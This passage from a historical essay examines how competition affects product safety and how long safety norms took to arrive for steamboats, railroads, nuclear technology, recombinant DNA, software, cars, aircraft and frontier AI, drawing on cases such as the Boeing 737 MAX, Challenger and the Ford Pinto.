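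Their model predicts that the most promising projects attract the most competitors, and that scientists therefore rush them the most. The data fit this prediction. Structures that looked more important beforehand drew more competition, took less time and were of lower quality.

Important proteins might be harder to study, which could lower quality without any race. To check this, Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. If difficulty were the whole explanation, a project's promise should be linked to its speed and quality as strongly for these scientists as for others, but the links were weaker. Although the two groups may differ in other ways, such as their equipment or choice of projects, this comparison is the most direct field evidence that competition itself makes people rush.

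The losses were large even though the race was not winner-take-all. Hill and Stein's earlier study of the same field, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), found that teams that lost a race received less attention but were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. Their later study still estimated that improving the low-quality structures added since the archive opened in 1971 would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total.

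The study shows that competition can reduce the care people take, but not that it leads to physical harm. An imprecise protein structure differs from a physical accident because other scientists can redo the work, and an early, rough structure may be more useful than a precise one that arrives a year later.

### Airline profits and accidents

In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents, and the link was clearest among smaller carriers.

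An airline that is short of money may spend less on maintenance or training. Competition can cause that shortage, but so can a recession or poor management. The study is therefore better evidence about financial pressure than about competition.

Airlines faced much more competition after Congress began to end federal control of fares and routes in 1978. If competition alone made airlines careless, accidents should have become more common. *Fear of Flying?*, Rose's 1992 review, found no sign of this, and accident rates continued their long decline. But the federal government still regulated safety, so airlines could not legally save money by going below its minimum standards. The airline record is therefore weak evidence of what would happen in an industry without such standards.

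### When competition makes products safer

Competition can improve safety if buyers can tell which product is safer. According to Askell and colleagues, such buyers will avoid a dangerous product or pay less for it, and a company that expects to stay in business also has a reputation to protect. A company that could permanently keep rivals out would have less reason to please those buyers. Software companies patched known flaws faster when rivals' products had the same flaws, probably for this reason.

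Buyers of advanced AI systems often can't make this comparison, just as buyers of software could not. They can learn from accidents, but only after someone has been hurt, and a single accident may be too serious to serve as a lesson.

Competition also does less damage if accidents cost a company enough in lost sales, lawsuits or fines, as in the two-firm example. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the risk also falls as skill becomes more important than cutting corners.

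A large lead also helps safety. If everyone's capability is public, μ = 1 and the teams are fully hostile, a leader ahead by 0.2 can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, while one ahead by 0.6 can maintain 0.6. Askell and colleagues likewise expect a leader who is far ahead to have less reason to trade safety for speed. But a lead protects safety only if the leader chooses to use it for that purpose, and rivals can't easily check whether the leader does.

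Learning that a rival is careful can build trust, but learning that it is close behind can encourage a company to cut corners. A company that publishes its safety tests may reveal both, because tests of what a model can do also show competitors how far the company has come.

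## Why safety norms arrive when they do

An effective safety norm for steamboat boilers came 37 years after the first clear warning, compared with three years for recombinant DNA. The table gives dates for all seven cases. A norm counts as effective if there is good reason to think it changed what developers did, and it is dated from the year it took effect.

| Case | First use | First clear warning | First norm | First effective norm | Years from warning to first norm | Years from warning to effective norm |
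|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1811 | 1816 | 1826 | 1853 | 10 | 37 |
| Railroad brakes and couplers | 1830 | 1869 | 1884 | 1900 | 15 | 31 |
| Nuclear weapons (accidental explosion) | 1945 | 1958 | 1968 | 1977 | 10 | 19 |
| Civilian reactors (emergency cooling) | 1957 | 1967 | 1971 | 1971 | 4 | 4 |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | 1971 | 1974 | 1974 | 3 | 3 |
| Commercial software | 1969 | About 1972 | 2004 | 2027, if on schedule | 32 | 55 |
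| Frontier AI | 2022 | 2023 | 2023 | Too early to say | 0 | At least 3 |

Most of these dates are open to argument, and some of the lags change a lot with a different choice.

- Steamboats reached the western rivers in 1811, and their boilers began exploding in large numbers around 1816. Alabama required inspections in 1826. If the clock starts in 1824, when a Philadelphia committee had proposed most of the remedies, the 37 years become 29.
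- No single document marks the first warning about railroad brakes and couplers. Westinghouse's patent of 1869 stands in for one, because by then an inventor was offering a remedy. Massachusetts passed its coupler law in 1884, and the federal deadline fell in 1900. Counting from late 1887, when a brake first worked on a 50-car freight train, gives only 13 years.
- RAND studied accidental nuclear explosions in 1958, the Pentagon set numerical limits in 1968, and the first bomb with modern protections entered the stockpile in 1977. For unauthorized use of weapons on NATO bases, the lag was only about four years.
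- The first full-scale American nuclear power plant opened in 1957. A federal task force warned in 1967 that a failure of emergency cooling could breach the containment, and the interim rules followed in 1971. But companies had needed a license since 1954, so by that measure the first norm came before the first plant. If the effective norm is the set of reforms after Three Mile Island, the lag is 12 years.
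- Robert Pollack objected to Janet Mertz's experiment in 1971, two years before anyone had cloned DNA in bacteria. Using the 1976 guidelines instead of the moratorium makes the lag five years.
- IBM announced in 1969 that it would sell software separately from its machines, and specialists understood the weakness of patching by the early 1970s. If Microsoft's internal process of 2004 is enough, the lag is 32 years rather than 55. The U.S. Defense Department had also published security criteria for computer systems in 1983, which would cut the wait for a first norm to 11.
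- For AI, the dates are the release of ChatGPT, the open letter asking for a pause, and the promises to the White House. Armstrong and colleagues had described the danger of a race in 2013, ten years before the letter.

Safety norms arrived fastest where a few developers depended on one agency for money or permission, and slowest where thousands of companies sold to millions of customers. If software is excluded, norms also seem to have arrived faster over time, although this pattern fits the lags no better. Seven cases are too few to show which pattern matters, but they can help test several mechanisms that scholars have proposed.

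### Disasters that force action

The most familiar explanation is that governments act after disasters. The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984, and Thomas Birkland later narrowed its meaning. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives Birkland's definition. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, it harms a particular place or group or reveals that such harm is possible, and officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time.

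A disaster exposes a failure of existing policy and gives people who already have a proposal a chance to get it adopted. They have to act quickly, because interest fades as the costs of the solution become clear. Birkland's *After Disaster* examines earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, for example, ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

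The *Moselle* explosion of 1838 fits Birkland's original theory well, since it helped a bill already before Congress become law. But the law hardly worked, which illustrates DeLeo and colleagues' warning that a new law does not prove anyone has learned anything. They also cite research finding that a single event seldom leads to change and that experience usually has to accumulate first, as it did through the explosions, fires and collisions before the much better law of 1852. Birkland has since called his original theory "rather mechanistic".

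Railroad brakemen mostly died one at a time, so no single accident put their deaths on the national agenda. Kingdon used a separate term, "indicators", for statistics that can put a problem on the agenda more slowly. Lorenzo Coffin's estimates and the federal casualty figures were indicators.

France is harder for the theory to explain. In 1823 its government regulated high-pressure steam engines and gasometers (large tanks for lighting gas), although neither had caused an accident there, according to Fressoz's article *The emergence of the technical safety standard in France, c. 1820*. Before selling a high-pressure boiler, a maker had to fit it with two safety valves and two discs of fusible metal, and the boiler had to pass a water-pressure test and receive a stamp, according to the official *Seconde instruction relative à l'exécution de l'ordonnance royale du 29 octobre 1823*. The US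 Congress did not require a water-pressure test until 29 years later.

French officials may have learned from disasters abroad, such as the fatal boiler explosion in London in 1815, which led to a parliamentary inquiry. DeLeo and colleagues note that the experience of neighboring places can influence policy. But Americans could also have read about the London explosion.

### Knowledge that trails practice

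Leveson argues that inventions often spread before engineers understand them well enough to make them safe. She compared computers with steam engines in *High-pressure steam engines and computer software* (1994), when computers were starting to control dangerous machinery. As she summarizes the steam history in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, engineers soon learned a great deal about heat and how steam behaves in a cylinder, but much less about how pressure built up in a boiler or how corrosion weakened it, so their safety devices failed. By her account, accident rates fell rapidly only once engineers understood these things, well after 1850.

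The unreliable Evans safety guard fits this description, and so does the emergency cooling that companies built into reactors before anyone had fully tested it.

Steamboats fit Leveson's explanation less well. Travel on them became much safer both before the 1852 law and just after it, while scientists still disagreed about why boilers burst. Crews could keep water above the flues without a theory of explosions. Leveson may be right about what engineers lacked, but partial knowledge was enough to prevent many of the deaths.

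In France, safety rules for steam boilers came before an understanding of why boilers exploded, and helped to produce it. *Beck Back in the 19th Century* (Fressoz, 2007) describes how state mining engineers kept a register of boilers, inspected each one every year and investigated every explosion in detail. A central commission compared their reports. French scientists were as puzzled by the explosions as anyone. One of their theories was that water could float above the hot metal on a cushion of steam, then fall back and flash into steam all at once. The government regulated boilers anyway and used the engineers' findings to revise its rules.

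Ignorance explains even less of the delay in software, where safety practice lagged behind what the profession already knew. Leveson's *The Therac-25* looks back at a software-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six people in the 1980s. Although a widely cited article had described the failures in 1993, Leveson found that engineers were still replacing mechanical safety devices with software decades after the accidents, because many believed that software doesn't fail.

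### Systems that grow hard to change

The historian Thomas Hughes argued that society can shape a technology fairly easily while it is young. As it grows, it acquires factories, along with trained workers, suppliers and customers who have reasons to keep it going much as it is. Hughes called this technological momentum. He developed the idea in a study of the German chemical industry, whose engineers had learned to make nitrates at high pressure for the First World War and afterward looked for other products they could make with the same plants and skills.

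The American freight railroads, whose cars constantly passed between companies' lines, were among the systems with the most momentum in the seven cases. The effective norm took 31 years to arrive.

A large system can still be easy to change. Momentum seems to depend a good deal on whether anyone has both the authority and the motive to overcome it. Southern railroads changed the width of their tracks in two days because they had agreed on a plan and expected to gain from it. Kennedy could order locks for the nuclear weapons in Europe, but no railroad president could tell the others which brake to buy.

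### Does the Collingridge dilemma hold?

Collingridge combined early ignorance with late cost. The two halves can fail separately, and in several cases one of them did.

People often knew about the hazard early. Anyone who watched a man step between two moving freight cars could see that he might be crushed. RAND described the risk of accidental nuclear explosions only a year after the United States began building weapons with the nuclear material sealed inside. Biologists worried about recombinant bacteria before such bacteria existed.

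Safety changes were also sometimes cheap when they were finally made. Microsoft could easily afford its 2002 security halt, though the halt did little for customers with older software. Steamboat owners could add a pump to keep the boilers full at the dock without redesigning the boilers.

Collingridge's argument holds best for reactors. By the time the Semiscale results arrived, companies had ordered dozens of large plants, and nobody could make those plants smaller. Even so, regulators could partly remedy this by making a plant run at lower power.

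*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues more generally that new technologies often do harm through known pollutants or known kinds of failure, which people can foresee even when the machine is unfamiliar. The worst delays come when nobody yet knows how the technology does harm. Chlorofluorocarbons, for example, seemed harmless until chemists found in the 1970s that they destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. If the paper is right, people assessing a young technology should ask whether anyone already understands how it could do harm.

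Collingridge regarded nuclear power as the clearest example of his dilemma, but the same article counts it among the successes. It estimates that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster caused about 35 deaths soon afterward, with about 4,000 cancer deaths expected, and compares this with an estimated 13,200 deaths from American coal plants in 2010 alone. The risks of nuclear power were poorly understood, but control over it was unusually strong. There were few plants, they had technically competent operators and several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules in principle. Control over recombinant DNA was similarly strong because the government paid for much of the research and could attach conditions.

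This criticism has limits, some of which the article states. It rejects only the extreme version of the dilemma, in which control is always impossible. A few decades without many deaths may be too short a test for rare disasters. Adding controls later works only if the damage done in the meantime is reversible. The article lists AI among the hardest technologies to govern because the term is loosely defined and covers many activities with different risks.

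Collingridge advised choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply and proceeding in small steps. The recombinant DNA guidelines, which NIH loosened as evidence arrived, came close to this approach.

### Hazards that law made acceptable

Fressoz thinks the usual story gives people in the past too little credit for foresight. He recounts a dispute in 1820s Paris, where a company wanted to build a gasometer ten times the size of London's largest. Opponents warned that an explosion could flatten the city, and pointed out that insurers would cover neither the gasometer nor their houses. Members of the Academy of Sciences, some of whom had a financial interest in gas lighting, conceded that an explosion would be disastrous for the neighborhood but called it practically impossible. The government allowed the project and imposed strict technical requirements.

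Fressoz, in *Modernity and the Climate Crisis*, calls this pattern "disinhibition", in which people consider a danger and then find a way to treat it as normal. He argues that permits, expert surveys and safety standards often helped by legitimizing what already existed. An early norm may therefore be less of an achievement than it appears, because it may mainly serve to let the technology proceed.

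American reactors had a similar start. The Price-Anderson Act provided the coverage that private insurers would not, which dealt with the insurance problem without changing the reactors themselves.

The theory fits the steamboat law of 1852 less well, because that law probably did make the boats safer. It is also hard to apply to the recombinant DNA moratorium, in which the experts stopped their own work. And a standard can do both, as the requirements for the Paris gasometer may have done by silencing its opponents and making it less likely to explode.

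Fressoz credits opponents with making some technologies safer. Around Marseille, soda factories gave off acid fumes that ruined vines and olive trees for miles. The authorities sided with the factories, and in 1816 the prefect jailed the protest leaders. Landowners went to court instead, and in the 1820s their suits made up about a tenth of all civil cases in Marseille and Aix. One landowner could win as much as 80,000 francs. A manufacturer then dug half-mile tunnels through chalk hills so that the chalk would absorb the acid. Factories kept using this expensive method only where neighbors kept suing.

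### Courts that fail to deter

Lawsuits can make a factory dig tunnels, so it isn't obvious why regulators are needed. In *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) try to explain why the United States turned from courts to regulators between 1887 and 1917. In their model, a company can escape any penalty by spending enough on lawyers, delay, political pressure or bribes, and it will do so whenever that is cheaper than the penalty.

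Suppose a precaution costs a company $10,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of an accident from 5 percent to 1 percent. An inspector who checks for the precaution catches half of the companies that lack it. The inspector's fine must be at least $20,000 to make the precaution worth buying ($10,000 divided by one half). A court acts only after an accident, so its penalty must be much larger. The penalty must be at least $200,000 if careful companies are exempt ($10,000 divided by 5 percent), or $250,000 if every company pays for its accidents ($10,000 divided by the 4-percentage-point reduction in risk).

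Suppose escaping a penalty costs $300,000 whatever the size of the company. The table shows the smallest penalties that would work as companies grow.

| Yearly cost of the precaution | Inspector's fine | Court penalty, careless companies only | Court penalty, all companies | What works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 | Courts or inspectors |
| $100,000 | $200,000 | $2 million | $2.5 million | Inspectors only |
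| $1 million | $2 million | $20 million | $25 million | Neither |

When courts work, they have an advantage over inspectors. A company that pays for all its accidents has no reason to buy precautions that don't help, while an inspector may require the same precaution of every company, even where it doesn't help. But as companies grow, they can escape the courts sooner than they can escape regulators, and a large enough company can escape both.

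Railroads fit this account. The courts made them pay little for injuries, and the Safety Appliance Act relied instead on small fines for missing equipment, a violation inspectors could see. But much of the railroads' protection came from legal doctrines that favored employers, and not obviously from bribery or pressure. Glaeser and Shleifer say the exact method of subversion doesn't matter for their purposes, which makes their theory hard to refute.

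The history of steamboats is evidence against Glaeser and Shleifer's theory. They write that in 1830 American courts could usually deal with the harm that businesses caused. But lawsuits did little to deter steamboat owners, partly because many were too poor to be worth suing, rather than too powerful to lose. Congress also began regulating steamboats in 1838, half a century before the period the theory covers.

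The Marseille lawsuits also fit this argument poorly, because officials sided with the factories and judges did not. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* objects more broadly that companies can subvert regulators as well as courts, so neither is always the better choice.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated safety

A norm can also become much less effective after decades of working well. *Social Control of Technological Risks* includes aviation among its success stories, but it appeared before two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other.

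In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering an entirely new plane. But in July 2011 American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 planes from Airbus. Boeing decided within weeks to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, because that would be much quicker.

The larger engines had to sit farther forward and higher on the wing, which tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push it down. At first MCAS could move the tail surface that controls pitch by only 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at low speeds, but still allowed it to rely on a single sensor.

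Airlines wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required it. Anything that made the MAX seem like a different plane therefore threatened sales, and Boeing persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration to leave the MCAS flight-control software out of the pilots' manual.

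In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the pilots could not regain control. An FAA analysis soon afterward estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency sent pilots instructions and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way. The two accidents killed 346 people.

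The FAA had long let manufacturers' employees do part of the certification work on its behalf. This means the agency doesn't have to match the industry's expertise, but the people checking the plane work for the company that wants to sell it. A 2020 report by the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee blamed production pressure, unsafe assumptions about how pilots would react, concealment by Boeing and weak oversight by the FAA. It cited an internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of respondents who did this delegated work reported undue pressure. The report also described FAA managers overruling their own specialists in Boeing's favor.

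Competition is better documented in the Boeing case than in most of the seven cases. It explains why Boeing chose to update an old plane quickly and why it resisted new training. It doesn't explain everything, because Airbus faced the same pressure. Airbus had an easier engineering problem, since the A320 stands higher off the ground, which left more room for large engines.

The planes returned to service in the United States from late 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors. The FAA now required simulator training. That December Congress passed a law that still let manufacturers' employees do certification work for the FAA, but required the FAA to approve each of them. It also required manufacturers to disclose systems like MCAS, and set a two-year deadline after which new planes would need a modern system of cockpit alerts. Two versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline,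 so in 2022 Congress lifted it in exchange for other safety improvements.

In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. The FAA capped production of the plane at 38 a month. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates that clear individual planes for delivery, which the FAA had issued itself since 2019. In October it raised the production cap to 42.

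### Challenger and the slow acceptance of risk

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals called O-rings failed in the cold. *Reflections on safety*, an article by a former spacecraft test engineer, tells the story mainly through the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the investigating commission. Engineers at the contractor, Thiokol, had recommended a delay the night before the launch. NASA's managers resisted until Thiokol's managers approved the launch. The agency wanted frequent launches to justify what it had spent on the shuttle.

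In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. Engineers had found hot gas damaging the O-rings years earlier. They studied the damage, concluded that the seals still had a margin of safety, and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. When later flights showed somewhat worse damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. On the night before the launch, the Thiokol engineers had good reason to worry about the cold, but NASA's procedures required numbers, and the engineers had little data on how the seals behaved at such low temperatures.

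Feynman's criticism overlaps with Vaughan's account. He wrote that the criteria for flight shifted "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments", so that launches could stay on time. He and Vaughan differ more over how much the managers deceived themselves. According to *Reflections on safety*, managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it at 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

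Vaughan's theory explains part of what happened at Boeing, where MCAS grew more powerful in steps and nobody properly reassessed it as a whole. It fits less well with Boeing's 2021 admission that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury acquitted the only one prosecutors charged. The distinction matters for prevention because penalties may discourage someone from hiding a change, but they do little about engineers who sincerely believe they are following the rules.

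NASA also had no rival shuttle to beat, so schedule pressure can weaken a safety norm even when it comes from budgets and promises. Some organizations resist this pressure better. *Reflections on safety* gives the example of SUBSAFE, the U.S. Navy's program for certifying submarine hulls, which began in 1963 after the loss of the USS *Thresher*. The Navy has not lost a certified submarine since. The *Scorpion*, lost in 1968, had gone to sea without certification, partly because of schedule pressure.

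## What decides the content of safety norms

Once people agree that a technology must become safer, they still have to decide who must do what. For about forty years, American officials responded to traffic deaths mainly by trying to improve drivers and roads. In 1966 Congress also required safer cars. By then cars had killed well over a million Americans, and several of the remedies had been on sale for a decade.

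### Six kinds of rule

Most of the rules in the seven cases are of six kinds, and a single law often combines several.

| Kind of rule | What it requires | Example | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Whoever causes harm pays for it | Presumed negligence after a boiler explosion, 1838 | Victims may not sue, or the owner may be unable to pay |
| Licensing | Only qualified people may do the work | Steamboat engineers, 1852 | Skill can't make up for every bad design |
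| Inspection | Someone examines the product | Yearly boiler tests, 1852 | The inspector may have no clear standard |
| Required device | The product must have a particular part | Fusible alloys on steamboats, 1852 | The device may not work |
| Performance target | The product must achieve a result by any means | Brakes that let the engineer control a train's speed, 1893 | Companies may design for the test and not for real accidents |
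| Limit on use | Nobody may run the product beyond some point | Lower power for some reactors, 1971 | People lose part of the product's benefit |

Six kinds of safety rules apply to cars. Injured people can sue the maker, drivers need licenses, and many states inspect cars. A new car must have seat belts and pass crash tests, and its driver must obey speed limits. The choice among these rules affects who pays. Drivers and taxpayers pay for most of the cost of licensing and better roads, while manufacturers pay at least the initial cost of a stronger car.

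### When safety meant drivers and roads

Most people killed by cars in the early twentieth century were pedestrians, and most of those pedestrians were children. Drivers in fatal accidents faced heavy fines and often manslaughter charges, according to History News Network's *Children Versus Cars*. The historian Peter Norton estimates in *Street Rivals* that traffic accidents probably killed well over 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, three or four times as many as in the decade before.

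In 1923 about 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a law requiring every car to have a device limiting its speed to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and motorists' clubs campaigned against it, and voters rejected it. In *Fighting Traffic* (2008), Norton argues that the petition scared the car industry and its allies into organizing. They promoted the idea that streets were for cars and that careless pedestrians, or "jaywalkers", shared the blame for accidents.

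Norton later divided the history into four periods, which UNC's *History of Traffic Safety Paradigms in the United States* summarizes. Until the 1920s, people mostly held drivers responsible. From then until the 1960s, officials relied on the "three E's": educating road users, enforcing traffic laws and engineering better roads. In the 1960s they added protection for car occupants in a crash, and since the 1980s they have again put more weight on drivers' behavior. In *Four Paradigms* (2015), Norton warns historians against judging one period by the standards of another. Americans in the 1920s responded to traffic deaths, but with different remedies than later generations would have chosen.

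Presidents, police, highway engineers and the car industry all supported the three E's. President Truman complained in 1946 that anyone could buy a Missouri driver's license for 25 cents at a drugstore, according to Weingroff's *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety*. In 1954 President Eisenhower set up a committee to promote local safety campaigns, chaired by the president of General Motors (GM). The committee declared December 1, 1955, Safe Driving Day and hoped for 24 hours without an accident. Eighty-nine people died in traffic that day, compared with 81 on the comparable day in 1954, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

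Defenders of the approach could cite a fall in traffic deaths from 11.4 per 100 million vehicle-miles in 1940 to 5.2 in 1962. But people were also driving much more, so deaths per 100,000 Americans barely changed, from 26.1 in 1940 to 24.9 in 1964. Like steamboat passengers before 1852, motorists became safer per mile while total deaths grew.

### What crash-injury research added

Hugh DeHaven, a researcher at Cornell University, studied why some people survive falls from great heights. He found that survivors had landed on something that gave way, with the force spread over much of the body. In the early 1950s his group applied the same idea to cars. For sixty days, highway patrolmen and doctors in selected areas recorded the damage to each wrecked car and the injuries of the people in it.

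According to Ronan's *Seat Belts* (1979), the Cornell researchers found that being thrown from the car in a crash more than doubled the risk of significant injury, though many people believed it would save them. The researchers recommended stronger door latches and seat belts, which could help regardless of who, if anyone, was at fault, so preventing injuries no longer depended on preventing crashes.

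Carmakers disagreed about how to respond to these findings. Ford compared 81 crashed cars that had belts with 81 similar cars that did not, and reported an improvement of about 60 percent for injuries of any degree. Ford and Chrysler gave the Cornell project $600,000 between 1955 and 1957, about half its budget. GM refused to contribute. Its safety engineer, Howard Gandelot, chaired an industry committee that called belts "not essential for safe driving" and said it would be unethical to recommend them until engineers knew whether belts helped or hurt.

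The committee's evidence included an experiment with drugged dogs strapped into a falling cage. Other engineers pointed out that the straps were window washers' belts fastened across the dogs' stomachs. Ford and Chrysler rejected the committee's report, and the industry never released it.

### Did safety sell?

Car manufacturers often said that customers did not want safety. They cited Nash, which put seat belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that people had used only 1,000 of them. But Nash had designed the belt to hold a sleeping passenger in a reclining seat and had not advertised it as protection in a crash.

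The other example was Ford, which made stronger door latches and a safer steering wheel standard on its 1956 models and sold belts and padding as options. It raised its advertising budget by 30 percent, to about $21.8 million, and set aside a third for safety. Chevrolet, GM's biggest make, advertised speed and style and outsold Ford, and people in the industry summed up the year as "Ford sold safety and Chevy sold cars". Ford's managers had already ordered less emphasis on safety in early 1956.

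Ronan's figures for each company's share of new cars do not show a collapse.

| Company | 1954 | 1955 | 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | 50.7% | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| Ford | 30.9% | 27.6% | 28.4% |
| Chrysler | 12.9% | 16.8% | 15.5% |

Ford's market share rose slightly in the year of the campaign. In a 1966 summary, Ford called the campaign a success and reported that Chevrolet gained 2.8 percentage points while GM's Buick, Oldsmobile and Pontiac lost 2.7. Much of Chevrolet's gain may therefore have come from GM's other makes. In *The Influence of Ralph Nader's Book, Unsafe at Any Speed*, Gringhuis (1969) was not convinced, because Chevrolet was the Ford car's closest competitor and had pulled further ahead.

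One model year of sales isn't enough to settle the question. Chevrolet had new styling and a popular new engine, while the Ford had hardly changed, so nobody knows how many Fords the company would have sold without the campaign. Both favorable accounts also came from interested parties. Ronan wrote for the federal agency that regulates cars, and Ford wrote its summary while Congress was considering a safety law.

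About one in seven Ford buyers ordered belts, more than the company had expected. Some buyers were therefore willing to pay for safety, though most went without belts. Competition also had some effect, since GM first refused to offer belts but made them optional in late 1955. But when Consumers Union, a product-testing group, tested 39 brands of belt in 1956, two-thirds failed. Buyers could not tell which belts would hold in a crash, just as software customers later could not see security flaws.

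GM had a further reason to dislike the campaign. If advertisements about crashes made driving seem dangerous, every carmaker could lose sales. Ralph Nader, a young lawyer who became the industry's best-known critic, wrote that GM executives had pressed Ford to stop.

### Nader and the 1966 Act

Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* appeared in November 1965. In the first chapter, Nader accused GM of selling a small car, the Chevrolet Corvair, that could go out of control in turns. In the rest of the book, he argued that manufacturers had ignored the "second collision", in which people hit the inside of the car. He told a Senate subcommittee that a civilized society should protect even "the nut behind the wheel" from dying for a moment's carelessness.

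Kenneth Stonex, a GM safety engineer, replied that roads offered far more scope for improvement than cars did. Gringhuis saw no conflict, since improving one did not prevent improving the other. Nader suspected that GM preferred to talk about roads because the public paid for them.

The Senate began its hearings before Nader's book came out, so he did not start the campaign for a law. GM hired a private detective, who testified that his job was to look into Nader's religion and sex life for something that would silence him. The company's public humiliation made the bill easier to pass. President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on September 9, 1966.

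The Act required the federal government to set safety standards for new vehicles and makers to certify that their cars met them. William Haddon, a public health doctor, became the first head of the agency that wrote the standards. The first requirements included seat belts and steering columns that absorbed energy in a crash. On the same day, Johnson signed a second law that continued the older approach by pushing states to improve driver education, licensing and roads.

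Jameson Wetmore, who studies technology and ethics, describes this change in *Redefining Risks and Redistributing Responsibilities* (2004) as partly a dispute over duties. Some safety advocates wanted devices that would make up for "irresponsible" behavior instead of waiting for people to behave better. Leonard Evans, a former GM researcher, still emphasizes behavior instead, arguing on his website, Science Serving Society, that a person's risk depends overwhelmingly on their own behavior and that of other road users.

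Since the early 1970s, courts have also let people sue carmakers over the extra injury that a defective design causes in a crash, according to the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994). The Cato Institute points out that if courts in such lawsuits judge reasonable care by an industry's usual practice, the standard may be too low, because usual practice can lag behind what is worth doing.

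### The Ford Pinto memo

The best-known of these lawsuits involved the Ford Pinto, a small car introduced in 1970 whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. Ford is often said to have calculated that paying burn victims would be cheaper than fixing the tank, but the legal scholar Gary Schwartz showed in his 1991 article *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* that the memo usually quoted as proof was about something else. Leigey and Stelzmiller (2022) still tell much the same story in a reference entry.

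Ford's engineers wrote the memo in 1973, about three years after the Pinto went on sale, to oppose a proposed federal rule on fuel leaks in rollovers. The memo covered all American cars and light trucks and did not discuss rear-end collisions. The costs it counted were losses to society, not what Ford expected to pay in lawsuits, and its value of $200,000 for a life came from the government's traffic safety agency.

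| Item | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Vehicles saved | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| Total benefit | | | $49.5 million |
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | $137.5 million |

At these values, the rule's costs would have been almost three times its benefits. The result depended heavily on the value assigned to a life, because at about $690,000 per life the benefits would have matched the costs. That is roughly $5 million in today's money, less than half the figure the Department of Transportation now uses.

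Schwartz also corrected the number of deaths. *Mother Jones* magazine had claimed in 1977 that Pinto fires had killed at least 500 people, while federal investigators counted 27. The Pinto's overall death rate was about average for a small car, but it was worse than average for fatal rear-end fires. A trade journalist at WardsAuto who had repeated the story corrected himself after a Ford manager pointed him to Schwartz's article.

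None of this clears Ford entirely. Evidence in the main civil trial suggested that its managers knew of inexpensive ways to protect the tank and decided against them. Epstein, a law professor who wrote about a later criminal trial in Indiana, reported that critics also blamed competition, charging that Ford had hurried to sell a car weighing under 2,000 pounds and costing under $2,000. The Indiana jury acquitted the company. No federal rule on rear-end fuel leaks applied to the Pinto until the 1977 models.

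### Rules for the last accident

Officials often write rules to prevent the accident that has just happened, but some rules address accidents that have never happened. Much of what regulators required after Three Mile Island, such as better training for operators, was meant to prevent a similar accident. The 1971 rules on emergency cooling were about a large pipe break that no commercial reactor had suffered, and biologists wrote the rules for recombinant DNA to prevent accidents they had only imagined.

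It doesn't explain the 1966 Act well either. Nearly 50,000 people had died on the roads the year before, mostly in separate crashes much like those of earlier years, and the new rules came from a different view of what caused these deaths.

### Rules that copy leading firms

A more cynical explanation is that large companies welcome rules that match what they already do, because the rules burden their rivals. Its best-known source is the historian Gabriel Kolko, who argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that railroad executives themselves had wanted the federal government to regulate rates. Rate wars and secret discounts kept breaking up their private agreements on prices, which the companies could not enforce but a federal agency could.

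Kolko's critics thought he had treated some executives' support as if it explained the whole policy. Edward Purcell found that merchants, farmers, shippers and railroad men all sought regulation that served their own needs, and that no one group controlled the result. Albro Martin argued that after 1906 regulators repeatedly denied the railroads higher rates and left them short of money to invest, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the regulators served the railroads.

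Kolko wrote mostly about prices, and the explanation works less well for railroad safety. The 1893 law fit the coupler the industry had already chosen. But most of the railroad officials at the hearings opposed the bill, and they had little reason to oppose it if it would mainly have hurt their rivals. The steamboat law of 1852 required a pump that was already spreading, but it also required fusible alloys, which few boats had.

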